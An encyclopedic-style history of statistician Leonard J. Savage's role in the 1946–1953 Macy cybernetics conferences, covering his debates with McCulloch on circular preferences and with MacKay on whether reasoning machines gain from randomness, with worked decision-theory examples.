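# Leonard J. Savage at the Macy cybernetics conferences, 1946 to 1953

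## Who Savage was and what records of his part in the conferences survive

Leonard J. "Jimmie" Savage (1917–1971) was an American mathematician and statistician whose book *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) became a standard account of how a rational person chooses under uncertainty. He belonged to the group that met at the Macy conferences, ten meetings on cybernetics that the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation held between March 1946 and April 1953. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Its main subject is feedback, in which a system uses the result of one action to correct the next, as a thermostat does, or a person reaching for a glass.

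Savage's name is on the first list of members. Five years later, at the eighth conference in March 1951, he argued with the neuropsychiatrist Warren McCulloch over whether a person's values fit on a single scale, and with the physicist Donald MacKay over whether a reasoning machine benefits from chance. The rest of his membership is much harder to document.

### Savage up to 1953

Savage was born Leonard Ogashevitz in Detroit and began his studies there. He then moved to the University of Michigan, where he majored in chemical engineering before switching to mathematics. He graduated in 1938 and completed his doctorate in 1941 under Sumner Myers. His doctoral subject, before he turned to statistics, was differential geometry, which uses calculus to study curved surfaces and spaces and has little to do with probability.

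Savage turned to statistics during the war. He worked at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and served as chief statistical assistant to John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped design the digital computer and founded game theory, the mathematics of choice against opponents. He also joined Columbia University's Statistical Research Group, which worked on military problems during the war. He later credited Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis as his mentors in statistics.

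After the war Savage went to the University of Chicago, where much of his work concerned decisions. He and Friedman proposed a curve relating money to satisfaction that could explain why the same person buys both insurance and lottery tickets. In 1951 he introduced a rule for choosing without known odds, which is to pick the option whose worst possible regret is smallest. Regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best option would have in the same circumstances.

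This work relies on three terms. Utility is a number given to an outcome so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. Expected utility is the average of an option's possible utilities, each weighted by its probability. Personal probability, also called subjective probability, measures a person's degree of belief, as shown by their choices.

Suppose a farmer can harvest today or wait a week. Harvesting today brings in a decent crop, with a utility of 60, whatever the weather. Waiting brings in a full crop, with a utility of 100, if the week stays dry, and a ruined one, with a utility of 10, if it rains. If the farmer puts the chance of rain at 0.3, waiting has an expected utility of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 10 = 73, so the farmer should wait. If the farmer puts it at 0.5, the expected utility of waiting falls to 55, so the farmer should harvest today. The two options are equal when the chance of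 rain is 4/9, or about 0.44.

The 60 means that the farmer values the early crop for certain as much as a lottery with a 5/9 chance of the full crop and a 4/9 chance of the ruined one. Once such numbers are fixed, the farmer's choice shows what the farmer believes about rain. A farmer who maximises expected utility and harvests today must think rain at least 4/9 likely. A neighbour with the same utilities may wait, without either of them making an arithmetic mistake, because they have different personal probabilities.

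### The conferences and the people in them

The Macy Foundation existed to support medical research, and Frank Fremont-Smith, who organised its conferences, wanted specialists to talk to people outside their own fields. According to *The Macy Conferences*, an online summary by the American Society for Cybernetics, he told the sixth meeting that effective communication across the sciences was perhaps the most urgent need of the time. The cybernetics series grew out of a smaller meeting in May 1942 on hypnosis and the conditioned reflex. After the war the foundation enlarged that group into a standing membership, the core group, and added guests for particular meetings. The summary lists Savage among the scholars who joined then, under mathematics, with von Neumann, Norbert Wiener and Walter Pitts.

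McCulloch chaired all ten conferences. He and Pitts had written a paper showing that networks of simplified nerve cells, each of which either fires or stays silent, can carry out the operations of logic. Wiener worked on machines that regulate themselves, and the conferences eventually took the name "cybernetics" from him. Von Neumann gave the opening talk, on digital computers, in March 1946.

The organisers chose the participants and topics carefully. Pias (2004), in *CYBERNETICS*, found in McCulloch's papers that McCulloch kept count of the disciplines: three mathematicians, three physiologists, three psychiatrists and so on. He weighed each recommendation against that balance and turned away outsiders who asked to come. The agenda for the first meeting paired related topics. Von Neumann described the computer, and the neurophysiologist Rafael Lorente de Nó supplied the biological parallel.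 Wiener described goal-seeking machines, and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth described goal-seeking in organisms. The last item paired problems from psychology and psychiatry with the mathematical theory of games.

That item came nearest to Savage's later work. Wiener and von Neumann told the first meeting that their theories would be useful in economics and political science, but the American Society for Cybernetics notes that no representative of either subject attended any of the conferences. Von Neumann and Savage, who had both worked with economists, were the nearest substitutes. Von Neumann missed the sixth conference and had dropped out by the eighth, so Savage defended utility in 1951 without the other mathematician in the group who had done most for the idea.

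Von Neumann may well have brought Savage into the conferences, since the two had worked together during the war. This is a guess, because the membership lists don't include sponsors.

### Where the rosters place Savage

The Society prints the full list of core members for the March 1946 conference and, for each later conference, only the names of those who joined, left or did not attend.

| Conference | Date | Savage in the Society's summary | Published record |
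|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | March 1946 | On the core list | None |
| 2nd to 5th | October 1946 to spring 1948 | No change noted | None |
| 6th and 7th | March 1949, March 1950 | No change noted | Transactions, with discussion |
| 8th | March 1951 | Reported as speaking | Transactions, with discussion |
| 9th | March 1952 | Did not attend | Transactions, with discussion |
| 10th | April 1953 | "No changes" to the core group | Transactions, papers only |

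The American Society for Cybernetics warns against reading this as five years of steady attendance followed by one absence. Its compilers noted a change in the core roster only where an earlier author had mentioned one, and they do not claim the result is definitive for any meeting. They vouch only for the guest lists, and Savage was never a guest.

Their marks for other members show that a blank proves little about attendance. The anthropologist Gregory Bateson is marked absent in 1951 and has no mark of return in 1952, but the same summary describes the talk on humour he gave that year. The psychologist Heinrich Klüver missed the fourth conference and appears, unmarked, in the discussions of the sixth and seventh. So the blanks from October 1946 to March 1950 do not show that Savage attended, and the "no changes" of April 1953 does not settle whether he came back after missing a year. On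 this evidence, Savage is listed in 1946, present and speaking in 1951, and absent in 1952.

The Society gives no reason for the absence. McCulloch opened the 1952 conference by complaining that conflicting schedules had kept a number of regulars away, which may or may not have been why Savage was absent. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, argued at the conference that a chess machine would need random tactics before it could beat human opponents. This was relevant to Savage, who had attacked MacKay's use of randomness a year earlier.

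The Transactions, the edited volumes that the foundation published for the last five conferences, are better evidence of who attended and what they said. Pias (2016), in *Cybernetics*, reissued them in one 734-page book. Its subtitle gives the dates 1946–1953, which a note in the library catalogue of the College of the Holy Cross corrects to 1949–1953. For those years, the edition makes it simple to establish who said what at which meeting, and even who sat where, as Fredrikzon (2021) observed in the review *Cybernetics*.

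Any shorter remarks Savage made in 1949, 1950 or 1951 would be in those transcripts. The Society's summary lists no contributions from him at the sixth and seventh conferences, and only the two disputes at the eighth. This is weak evidence that he said nothing else, because the compilers meant their entries as illustrations and covered each two-day meeting in about a page.

### Why the record is thin

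The first five of the ten conferences have no published proceedings. After the third, McCulloch summarized the main points of the first three and sent his account to the participants. The anthropologist Margaret Mead took notes, but in a private shorthand that the American Society for Cybernetics calls indecipherable, and early attempts at recording left only fragments. This gap matters especially for studying Savage, who had been von Neumann's assistant. Von Neumann's absences began with the sixth conference, so if the two ever discussed utility in front of the group, they probably did so at one of the first five.

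McCulloch's papers, now at the American Philosophical Society, add a little to the record. *Josiah Macy, Jr. Foundation Meeting #1* (1946) is a file of 27 pages. Its subject headings include the statistician Abraham Wald, the logician Kurt Gödel and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, none of whom is on the roster for that meeting, so a name in the file would not show that the person attended. *Josiah Macy, Jr. Foundation Meeting #8* (McCulloch, 1949), the file for the March 1951 conference, has 68 pages, but the catalogue dates them to 1949 and 1950, so they cannot be minutes of that meeting. Its headings include McCulloch, Fremont-Smith and two other members, but not Savage.

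Printed dialogue survives for the conferences from 1949 on. Heinz von Foerster, a physicist newly arrived from Vienna, edited the volumes with help from Mead and the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber. At first the editors had only a stenographer's shorthand to work from. After the first volume, one participant, John Stroud, pressed them to use tape recorders and offered to bring his own. Von Foerster admitted in a draft preface, which his co-editors completely rewrote, that the editors rearranged, smoothed and condensed what people had said. They kept first names and some of the jokes and barbs to preserve the feel of live talk.

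The speakers could also edit the record before publication. In a letter of January 1953 that Pias quotes, McCulloch wrote, "We fight in our shirt sleeves," and explained that nothing went to press until every man had been able to "delete the more objectionable phrases". Savage and McCulloch would both have had that chance with their 1951 exchange, so the printed version should be a fair guide to the positions each was willing to own, but it is less reliable on how heated the argument became.

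For the tenth conference, even this kind of record is missing. Teuber thought the discussion so empty that he threatened to resign if anyone published it. The others gave way, and the volume published two years later contains papers without the discussion. If Savage attended in 1953 and spoke only in the discussion, the volume will not include anything he said.

Although the discussions are missing, McCulloch's *Summary of the Points of Agreement Reached in the Previous Nine Conferences* surveys what the group had agreed on. He cautioned his listeners that they might find the consensus more often in his statement than in the published Transactions. As chairman, he had spent years watching faces and guessing which side each person would take before giving them the floor. A survey made this way, by one party to the dispute over values, is poor evidence of what Savage had conceded.

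Historians of the conferences have mostly written about other participants. *The Cybernetics Group* (Heims 1991), the first major history of the meetings, concentrated on the psychologists, anthropologists, sociologists and psychiatrists and left out the engineers, biologists and mathematicians. Steve Heims had already written a book on two of the mathematicians, Wiener and von Neumann, so neither book focused on Savage. Heims also tried to contact the surviving participants, but most, including Savage, had died by the time he finished.

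Claus Pias edited the transcripts partly as a corrective to Heims. According to Fredrikzon, Pias sees three models at the core of cybernetics: the logic of nerve nets, Claude Shannon's theory of information, and the theory of feedback and purpose. The theory of rational choice is not among them. That omission may fairly reflect how the group spent its time. The philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy sorted the ten conferences into some fifty-four units of discussion, and only one dealt with the theory of games.

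The American Society for Cybernetics based its account of the 1951 disputes on this later literature, chiefly Heims and Dupuy, and covers each dispute in about two sentences. The three claims most relevant to Savage are that he gave a presentation on decision theory, that McCulloch objected to measuring values on one dimension, and that Savage told MacKay that randomness could only make a problem-solver less efficient. All three are paraphrases written decades after the meeting by people who were not there.

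## Savage and McCulloch on whether values fit on one scale

The American Society for Cybernetics says Savage gave a presentation on decision theory, but the table of contents of the eighth conference's volume lists no paper by him. The presentation was therefore probably a long contribution to the discussion of someone else's paper. The most likely candidate is a paper by the psychologist Alex Bavelas, who described game-like experiments on how small groups communicate. According to the Society, participants discussed at one point whether von Neumann's game theory applied to those experiments. Game theory starts from numbers for what each outcome is worth to each player, so an explanation of utility would have fitted there.

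The Society's paraphrase of McCulloch's objection to a one-dimensional measure doesn't include either man's reasons. Their own writings from those years are the best guide to them. In 1945, McCulloch published an argument against any single scale of values. Savage (1949) explored personal probability in *Psychological Probabilities*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. He started from the utility theory that von Neumann had developed with the economist Oskar Morgenstern.

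### What "measurable" means

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices among gambles meet a few conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility. The person must be able to compare any two gambles, and the comparisons must be transitive, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If the person ranks A above B and B above C, they must consider some gamble with A and C as its possible prizes exactly as good as B. Someone who prefers A to B must still prefer A when both are mixed with the same third prize at the same odds.

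The proof constructs the scale from the person's choices. The best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. For any outcome in between, there is a gamble between the best and the worst that the person would accept as an even trade. The outcome's utility is the chance of the best outcome in that gamble. If a concert has a utility of 0.6, a film has a utility of 0.2, and a coin toss decides between them, replacing each with its equivalent gamble gives a 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4 chance of the best outcome. Every gamble reduces in this way to a single chance of the best outcome, which is the gamble's expected utility. The person prefers whichever gamble has the larger chance.

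The resulting scale is like a temperature scale, with an arbitrary zero and unit. The farmer in the previous section gives a ruined crop 10, an early crop 60 and a full crop 100. Doubling every number and adding 5 gives 25, 125 and 205, and the farmer should still wait only if the chance of rain is below 4/9. Squaring the numbers also keeps the three crops in order, but it can change which choice is better. At a 0.5 chance of rain, harvesting today is better on the original scale, with 60 against an average of 55 for waiting, but waiting is better on the squared scale, with an average of 5,050 against 3,600.

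Choosing under uncertainty takes more than a ranking of outcomes. The philosopher Patrick Suppes gives an example in *Information Processing and Choice Behavior*. Someone must decide whether to go somewhere when going may turn out well or badly and staying is neutral. Knowing that good is better than neutral and neutral is better than bad isn't enough to decide. The person also needs to know how far apart the three outcomes are, which the utility scale shows.

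The theorem makes utility measurable only in a limited sense. A utility of 100 does not mean ten times as much satisfaction as a utility of 10, because moving the scale's zero changes the ratio. The theorem also does not allow anyone to add the farmer's utilities to a neighbour's, since each person's scale has its own zero and unit. The numbers summarise a pattern of choices and need not correspond to any quantity of pleasure.

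Fonseca, in *Leonard J. Savage, 1917-1971*, lists two papers on utility that Savage wrote with Milton Friedman, one before the 1951 meeting and one after it. The first, *The Utility Analysis of Choices Involving Risk* (1948), dealt with people who buy both insurance and lottery tickets. Suppose someone pays 120 to insure against a 1 in 100 chance of losing 10,000, and 2 for a lottery ticket with a one in a million chance of winning 1,000,000. The insurance is worth 100 on average and the ticket 1, so the buyer loses money on average on both.

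Buying insurance makes sense if each extra unit of money adds less utility than the one before, and buying a lottery ticket makes sense if it adds more. Friedman and Savage's curve allows for both because it flattens as income rises from a low level, steepens through a middle range and flattens again at the top. They suggested that the steep part might represent a move into a higher social class. Their theory was meant to predict what people do, and it did not assume that people calculate expected utility. People might choose as if maximising it, just as an expert billiard player makes shots as if calculating the angles.

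The second paper, *The Expected-Utility Hypothesis and the Measurability of Utility* (1952), replied to economists who suspected that the old idea of measurable pleasure had returned. Friedman and Savage accepted that the utility numbers are partly a convention. The hypothesis still has content, because a few choices among gambles fix a person's scale and later choices can then contradict it. They also argued that the underlying conditions seem reasonable, which is a different kind of support because a condition can seem reasonable even if people often break it.

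None of this requires the things people value to be alike. Someone looking for a flat can care about the rent, the light and the walk to work and still rank every flat on offer. Savage could have agreed with McCulloch's point in 1951 if McCulloch meant only that decisions involve several considerations, but McCulloch's earlier paper makes a stronger claim.

### McCulloch's circle of preferences

In *A Heterarchy of Values Determined by the Topology of Nervous Nets* (1945), supported by a grant from the Macy Foundation, McCulloch set out to show how a nervous system could have values that no scale can represent. He treated every purposive act as produced by a closed loop, in which a disturbance travels into the nervous system and returns as an action. When two acts are incompatible, the animal needs a loop for each and a connection through which one loop inhibits the other. The preferred act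 is the one whose loop inhibits the other.

Ranking many acts only requires more inhibitory connections. The top loop inhibits all the others, the second inhibits all those below it, and so on. The wiring for such a ranking can be drawn on a page with no lines crossing.

McCulloch then wired three loops differently, so that A's loop inhibits B's, B's inhibits C's and C's inhibits A's. On a flat page one connection now has to cross another, but on the surface of a ring doughnut none does. The net can be built with six neurons. An animal with this net chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. McCulloch called this arrangement a heterarchy of values, in contrast to a hierarchy. Arbib's *A Note on a Heterarchy of Values* concludes only that nothing in neural architecture implies a strict ranking of actions.

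McCulloch went further, arguing that a circle of preferences shows a consistency of a higher order than theories of value had imagined, rather than an inconsistency. The net is consistent in the sense that it gives the same answer each time it is given the same pair, and McCulloch thought that mathematics could describe it with topology instead of a scale. But the utility theorem requires answers to different pairs to be consistent with one another, and these aren't. If numbers represented the three preferences, A's number would be larger than B's, B's larger than C's and C's larger than A's, so A's number would have to be larger than itself.

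The net shows that circular preferences are possible. As evidence that they occur, McCulloch offers only one sentence, saying that experimental aesthetics, economics and research on conditioned reflexes had all produced cases under constant conditions. He cites none of these cases, and his only reference is to his 1943 paper with Pitts. He adds that one such case would have been enough to refute the idea of a common scale. That is logically correct, but the refutation then depends on how sound the case is.

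McCulloch gave a fuller account in a talk to a conference on goal-seeking mechanisms, published as a paper with Pitts, *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*. It describes rats deprived of both food and sex until half would choose one and half the other. McCulloch argued that if the two had a common measure, the rats should accept the same punishment to get either, but they put up with far more for sex. Rats could even be so hungry that almost all preferred food to sex, while still preferring sex to avoiding pain and avoiding pain to food. McCulloch added that he had met a similar circle of preferences in experimental aesthetics more than 20 years earlier and "could make nothing of it at the time".

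McCulloch names no experimenter and gives no figures for the rats, and a defender of utility could reasonably reply that the results fit on one scale. If the tests worked as the talk of punishment suggests, the rats were choosing among five outcomes: food, sex, food with a shock, sex with a shock, and neither. If these have utilities of 10, 8, 1, 3 and 2, respectively, a hungry rat prefers food to sex, accepts a shock for sex and refuses one for food, as McCulloch reports. The results refute only the simpler idea that a shock subtracts the same amount of value whether it comes with food or sex.

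A group's majority preferences can also be circular when no individual rat's are. Suppose one rat ranks food first, sex second and avoiding pain third. Another ranks sex first, avoiding pain second and food third, and a third ranks avoiding pain first, food second and sex third. Two of the three rats then prefer food to sex, two prefer sex to avoiding pain, and two prefer avoiding pain to food. The majorities need not be equal. A rat with a consistent ranking can hold at most two of these three preferences, so the percentages of rats holding each one can add up to no more than 200. McCulloch says "almost all" only of the choice of food over sex, which is consistent with this limit, since 90% of the rats could prefer food to sex while 55% preferred sex to avoiding pain and 55% preferred avoiding pain to food.

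Later experiments on people gave McCulloch's claim better support. The mathematician Kenneth May reported in 1954 that 17 of 62 college students had circular preferences among three imaginary marriage partners, who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. Each partner beat one rival on two of the three traits and lost to the other on two, so anyone who chose by counting traits would have circular preferences. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky produced circular preferences with gambles. Some people took the bigger prize when the odds were nearly the same, but took the better odds when the odds differed widely. Tversky had selected his subjects because they seemed likely to do this, so his result shows that stable circular preferences exist but gives little indication of how common they are.

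### Can a trader exploit someone with circular preferences?

According to a well-known argument, circular preferences are a mistake, however common they are. Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Suppes gave an early version in 1955, in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value*, and philosophers now call it the money pump. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each strongly enough to pay $1 for the better option. Starting with A, they pay $1 to swap it for C, another $1 to swap C for B, and another $1 to swap B for A. They then have A again and are $3 poorer.

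One reply is that the person could foresee this. Suppose they know that there will be exactly three offers, each open only to someone who took the one before. If they reach the third offer, they will take it and end with A, 3 poorer. The second offer is therefore a choice between keeping C, having paid 1, and ending with A, having paid 3. The person already prefers C to A, so they refuse the second offer. They have paid 1 for something they prefer to A, so the money pump has failed.

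Foresight doesn't always help, though. In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020), Johan Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz describe a trap that works because the victim thinks ahead. In one version, the person holds A and knows that two free swaps are coming, first for B and then, if they decline B, for C. They would accept C at the second swap because they prefer it to A. Declining B therefore means ending with C, and they prefer B to C, so they expect to accept B. But they prefer A to B, so they will pay 1 now to have both offers cancelled. They could have kept A for nothing by declining both swaps.

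A person with circular preferences can keep their money safe by deciding in advance to refuse every trade and sticking to it. But that means refusing to exchange A for C at the second swap despite preferring C, so the person escapes the trap by not acting on one of the three preferences. The trap shows that someone with circular preferences needs a further rule to choose by. It doesn't prove that circular preferences cost anyone money in practice, since few traders may offer such swaps in real life.

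The same need arises without a trader. If A, B and C are offered together, whichever one the person takes, they prefer another. In his paper, McCulloch considers the options only two at a time and does not say what the six-neuron animal would do with all three. In a later talk, he insists that when two circuits would produce opposite actions, one must dominate "or we die".

Two options are incomparable if a person neither prefers one nor finds them equally good. Suppose someone can't choose between a job at home and a job abroad. If the two were exactly equal, an extra 100 a year for one of them should settle the choice, but often it doesn't. Incomparability also rules out a single scale, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. But the trader can exploit it much less, since the person has no preference that would justify paying to swap. At most, the person might swap the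 better-paid job at home for the job abroad, and then swap that for the original job at home. They can avoid this by remembering the first offer.

### Predicting choices and judging them

In his paper, McCulloch judged theories of value by their predictions, and complained that they predicted choices not yet made less well than intuition did. By that test, circular choices count against utility theory, including the Friedman and Savage hypothesis of 1948. McCulloch and Savage therefore had a real disagreement on this point in 1951, and May's and Tversky's experiments support McCulloch, at least for some people and some choices.

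Savage's theory later came to rest on a different claim, that people *should* behave as though their beliefs were personal probabilities. Zappia, in *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox, and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities*, credits Savage with making this claim compelling. In this tradition, transitivity is also a claim about how people should behave. Suppes, in *Some Open Problems in the Foundations of Subjective Probability*, classes it as a pure axiom of rationality, one that holds anywhere and at any time. Evidence that people violate such an axiom does not refute it.

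How people react when someone points out a circle in their preferences would count as evidence. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954; 2nd ed. 1972), Savage reports that a circle among his own preferences made him uncomfortable, much as a contradiction among his beliefs did. When he looked at the three preferences side by side, he had no difficulty reversing one. Savage was describing only himself, and he was hardly neutral. But when Kenneth MacCrimmon put similar choices to business executives in the 1960s, most of those whose preferences formed a circle called it a mistake.

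In *Neuropsychological Foundations of Philosophy*, Suppes agrees with much of what supporters of Savage's general approach say about reasoning under uncertainty, but says that Savage and others gave it thin psychological foundations. McCulloch had at least proposed a mechanism.

His challenge is harder to dismiss where it concerns incomparable values. The utility theorem assumes that a person can compare any two options, but it is much less obvious that a reasonable person must be able to. One defence is that people do choose in the end, and their choices reveal their preferences. Fishburn notes in a survey of utility theory that some behavioural scientists insist on inferring preferences only from choices, but he does not adopt this view. In his talk McCulloch described a world of "many incomparable values, where fate compels us to choose". Someone forced to choose between two jobs may pick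 one and still have no view about which is better.

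## Savage and MacKay on whether a reasoning machine gains from chance

At the March 1951 conference, MacKay, a guest from King's College London, presented the paper *In Search of Basic Symbols*. According to the American Society for Cybernetics, he suggested that an automaton could reason inductively, drawing general conclusions from particular cases, if it used random strategies. Savage replied that randomness adds nothing to the imitation of human behaviour and can only make problem solving less efficient.

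Savage had a much stronger case for the claim about efficiency, which is largely mathematical, than for the psychological claim about human behaviour.

### How MacKay's machine would learn

MacKay described machines of this kind in *Mindlike Behaviour in Artefacts* (1951) and *The Epistemological Problem for Automata* (1956). The machines learn to recognise things by imitating them. When the outline of a triangle reaches the sensors, for example, an internal mechanism tries to trace it, and feedback shows how far the attempt is from the original. At first, the mechanism tries movements at random. Movements that reduce the error become more likely the next time, and the others become less likely.

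If the machine starts with equal odds of turning left or right at a corner, and each success doubles the odds of the turn that worked, then after five successful left turns the odds are 32 to 1, and the machine turns left about 97% of the time. After many triangles, the machine readily produces the whole sequence of movements as a unit. MacKay regarded that sequence as the machine's own symbol for a triangle, which no designer had to supply. A higher level of the machine could apply the same process to the activity of the lower level, and so form symbols for more abstract features.

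The learning is inductive because past successes shape what the machine expects. But the machine's probabilities govern what it does, whereas Savage's personal probabilities measure what someone believes. Suppose a light appears on the left 70% of the time and on the right 30%, in random order. A machine that randomly guesses left 70% of the time and right 30% will be right on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of trials, while one that always guesses left will be right on 70%. Both have learned the same fact about the light, but the first is right less often because it guesses randomly.

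People often guess like the first machine. The psychologist Lloyd Humphreys reported in 1939 that students who had to predict whether a light would come on guessed "yes" about as often as the light came on. David Grant and colleagues found much the same in 1951. A machine that spread its guesses would therefore imitate these people better than one that always gave the likelier answer, which counts against Savage's claim about human behaviour. He could have replied that people who spread their guesses are looking for a pattern, and that a machine could look for one by a fixed rule. A machine that imitates people well may still be bad at solving problems.

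Savage would also have known of a mechanical way to learn from experience without random choices. During the war, he worked in the same Columbia research group as the statistician Abraham Wald. Giocoli (2011) recounts in *From Wald to Savage* that a navy captain complained that tests of naval shells went on long after an experienced officer could see which firing method was better. In April 1943, Wald devised a test that determines, after each observation, whether the experimenter should accept a hypothesis, reject it or observe again.

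Suppose a batch of shells contains either 10% or 30% duds. The tester keeps a running ratio of how well 30% fits the results compared with 10%, starting at 1. Each dud multiplies the ratio by 0.3/0.1 = 3, and each good shell multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. The tester rejects the batch if the ratio reaches 19 and accepts it if the ratio falls to 1/19, which keeps the chance of either mistake to about 5%. If the first three shells are duds, the tester rejects the batch, and if the first 12 are good, the tester accepts it. The tester follows a fixed rule even though the results vary by chance.

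### Why a coin toss cannot raise expected utility

A mixed act is a choice left to a chance device with fixed odds. Suppose act A loses nothing in state 1 and 10 in state 2, and act B does the reverse. Losses are in units of utility, so a smaller expected loss means a larger expected utility. If state 1 has a probability of 0.6, the options compare as follows.

| Option | Loss in state 1 | Loss in state 2 | Expected loss | Worst expected loss in either state |
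|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Fair coin between A and B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The coin's expected loss of 5 is the average of A's 4 and B's 6. If a biased coin chooses A with probability *p*, its expected utility is *p* times A's plus (1 − *p*) times B's, which cannot exceed the larger of the two. The same limit applies to a random choice among any number of acts. Using a coin does no harm when the acts are equally good, as A and B would be if each state had a probability of 0.5. Otherwise, the coin sometimes selects the worse act.

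The last column leads to a different choice under the minimax rule, which is to make the worst expected loss as small as possible. A and B can each lead to a loss of 10, whereas a fair coin has an expected loss of 5 in either state. A biased coin would have an expected loss above 5 in one of the states. So under the minimax rule the person should toss a fair coin, even though under expected utility they should choose A if they think state 1 has a probability of 0.6.

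Savage knew the minimax rule well. His paper *The Theory of Statistical Decision*, a discussion of Wald's work, appeared in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* in the same month as the conference. Wald wanted a way to choose without probabilities for the possible states of the world. According to Giocoli, Wald saw that a statistician in this position resembled a player in one of von Neumann's games, with Nature as an opponent who picks the state. In such games, choosing among strategies at random can protect a player from the worst outcome.

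In his paper, Savage proposed applying the rule to regret instead of to the loss itself. An act's regret is the amount by which its loss exceeds the smallest loss possible in that state. Suppose act C loses 100 in state 1 and 50 in state 2, while act D loses 101 in state 1 and nothing in state 2. Minimising the worst loss means choosing C, which saves 1 in state 1 but risks losing an extra 50 in state 2. Since a loss of 100 is unavoidable in state 1, C's worst regret is 50 and D's is only 1, so minimising the worst regret means choosing D. In the example with A and B, regret and loss are the same because in each state one of the acts loses nothing, so the coin also halves the worst expected regret.

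The table also doesn't show that the coin protects the person only until it lands. If it lands on A, they may lose the full 10. If they then applied the minimax rule again, they would have to toss again and would never act, so they must commit to the result beforehand. There is also little reason to treat the weather, for instance, as an opponent, since it isn't trying to harm anyone.

The paper and the remark to MacKay are compatible if Savage assumed that a reasoning machine would have probabilities to act on. He had been working on personal probability since at least 1949, and a machine that learns from experience seems a natural place to use it. But the claim that randomness can *only* reduce efficiency is then incomplete without that assumption. Savage may have stated it in 1951 and the Society's brief paraphrase left it out. He also remained interested in the minimax rule, and gave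 it several chapters in his 1954 book.

### Opponents, forgetful machines and hard calculations

The averaging argument also assumes that the chances of the two states stay the same whatever the person chooses. An opponent who can predict the choice breaks this assumption. Suppose the opponent knows the machine's rule, but not how a coin will land, and sets the state to cause the largest loss. If the rule is to choose A, the opponent picks state 2, and if the rule is to choose B, the opponent picks state 1. Either way the machine loses 10. If the machine tosses a coin, it loses 5 on average whatever the opponent does, so tossing a coin has the higher expected utility, even by Savage's standard.

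The machine needs only to be unpredictable to its opponent, so a fixed list of choices would work as well as a coin if it looked random and the opponent never learned it. This still supports most of MacKay's case, because a designer who expects opponents to study the machine has a good reason to include a source of chance.

Chance can also help a decision maker with a poor memory. In 1997, the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein described a driver on a road with two identical exits who can't remember, on reaching an exit, whether it is the first or the second. Taking the first exit is worth 0, taking the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. A driver who always turns off gets 0, and one who never does gets 1. A driver who turns off with probability 1/3 at each exit has a 2/9 chance of taking the second and a 4/9 chance of passing both, for an average of 4 × 2/9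 + 1 × 4/9 = 4/3.

This is consistent with Savage's arithmetic. A single toss before the trip, to choose between always turning off and never turning off, could average no more than 1. The gain comes from tossing separately at each exit, which lets the driver pass the first exit and take the second. No fixed rule can do that without memory. A driver who could remember passing an exit would get 4 without any randomness. MacKay could have argued that a machine with little memory needs chance for the same reason.

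Limited computing time also supports MacKay's argument. To check whether a large number is prime, a computer can use a test that Michael Rabin published in 1980, building on work by Gary Miller. The computer picks smaller numbers at random and does a short calculation with each. If the large number isn't prime, at least three quarters of the possible picks will show that it isn't, and the chance that 20 independent picks all fail to show it is less than one in a trillion. A machine could in principle work out in advance which picks would be most informative, but that calculation might take longer than the test.

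Still, the need for chance in a calculation may be temporary. In *Various Techniques Used in Connection with Random Digits*, first published in 1951, von Neumann (1961) noted that a problem that seems solvable by random methods may also be solvable with a rigorously defined sequence, but he left this aside as a deeper mathematical question. Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena answered it for testing whether a number is prime in 2002, with an efficient test that uses no randomness, although Rabin's randomized test is usually faster in practice.

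Savage later accepted that real people may need randomness. In a 1962 discussion of why scientists randomise experiments, he suggested that the need arises because people are imperfect and perhaps because an investigation usually concerns more than one person. For example, a scientist who assigns patients to treatments at random can reassure readers who might otherwise suspect favouritism. An ideal reasoner working alone would not need to reassure anyone.

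### Getting unstuck and learning new tactics

A machine that only accepts improvements can also get stuck. Suppose it can adjust a dial one step at a time, and the five positions score 3, 5, 2, 4 and 9. Starting at the first position, it moves to the second and stops, because both neighbouring positions are worse. An occasional random jump would eventually take it to the 9. Trying all five positions in order would also find the 9, but this becomes impractical with more dials, since 20 dials have about 95 trillion combinations.

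Claude Shannon showed another solution at the same 1951 conference. His machine explored a maze by trying directions in a fixed order and remembered the route it found. If someone changed the maze, the machine could end up going in circles. A counter broke the loop after a set number of moves and sent the machine back to exploring, so it could escape without making random moves.

Savage was absent from the next conference, in March 1952, where Ashby supported MacKay's position in his paper on chess machines. Ashby set out the argument more fully that year in *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?* A machine that knows only its designer's tactics seems unable to discover better ones. Ashby's solution was to let a random source suggest tactics and have the machine keep those that won games. The random source needs no knowledge of chess, because the results of the games determine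 which suggestions the machine keeps. Ashby compared this to natural selection, which produces well-adapted animals from random variation.

Later chess machines showed that random tactics are useful, but that Ashby was wrong to think a machine needs them to beat people. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, though its designers were much weaker players than he was. It relied on searching enormous numbers of positions and judging them by criteria that people had largely chosen. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, used chance much as Ashby had proposed. It learned chess by playing against itself, with random variation in the moves it tried during training. In matches against other programs, it generally played the move that its search favoured.

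Later research on learning separates the value of exploring from the value of chance. Suppose a machine repeatedly chooses between two levers. One pays 1 with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.5, but the machine isn't given these probabilities. It tries each lever once and from then on pulls whichever has the higher average so far. The chance that the better lever pays nothing on its first pull while the worse one pays 1 is 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. The better lever's average is then 0 and the other's always stays above 0, so the machine pulls the worse lever forever.

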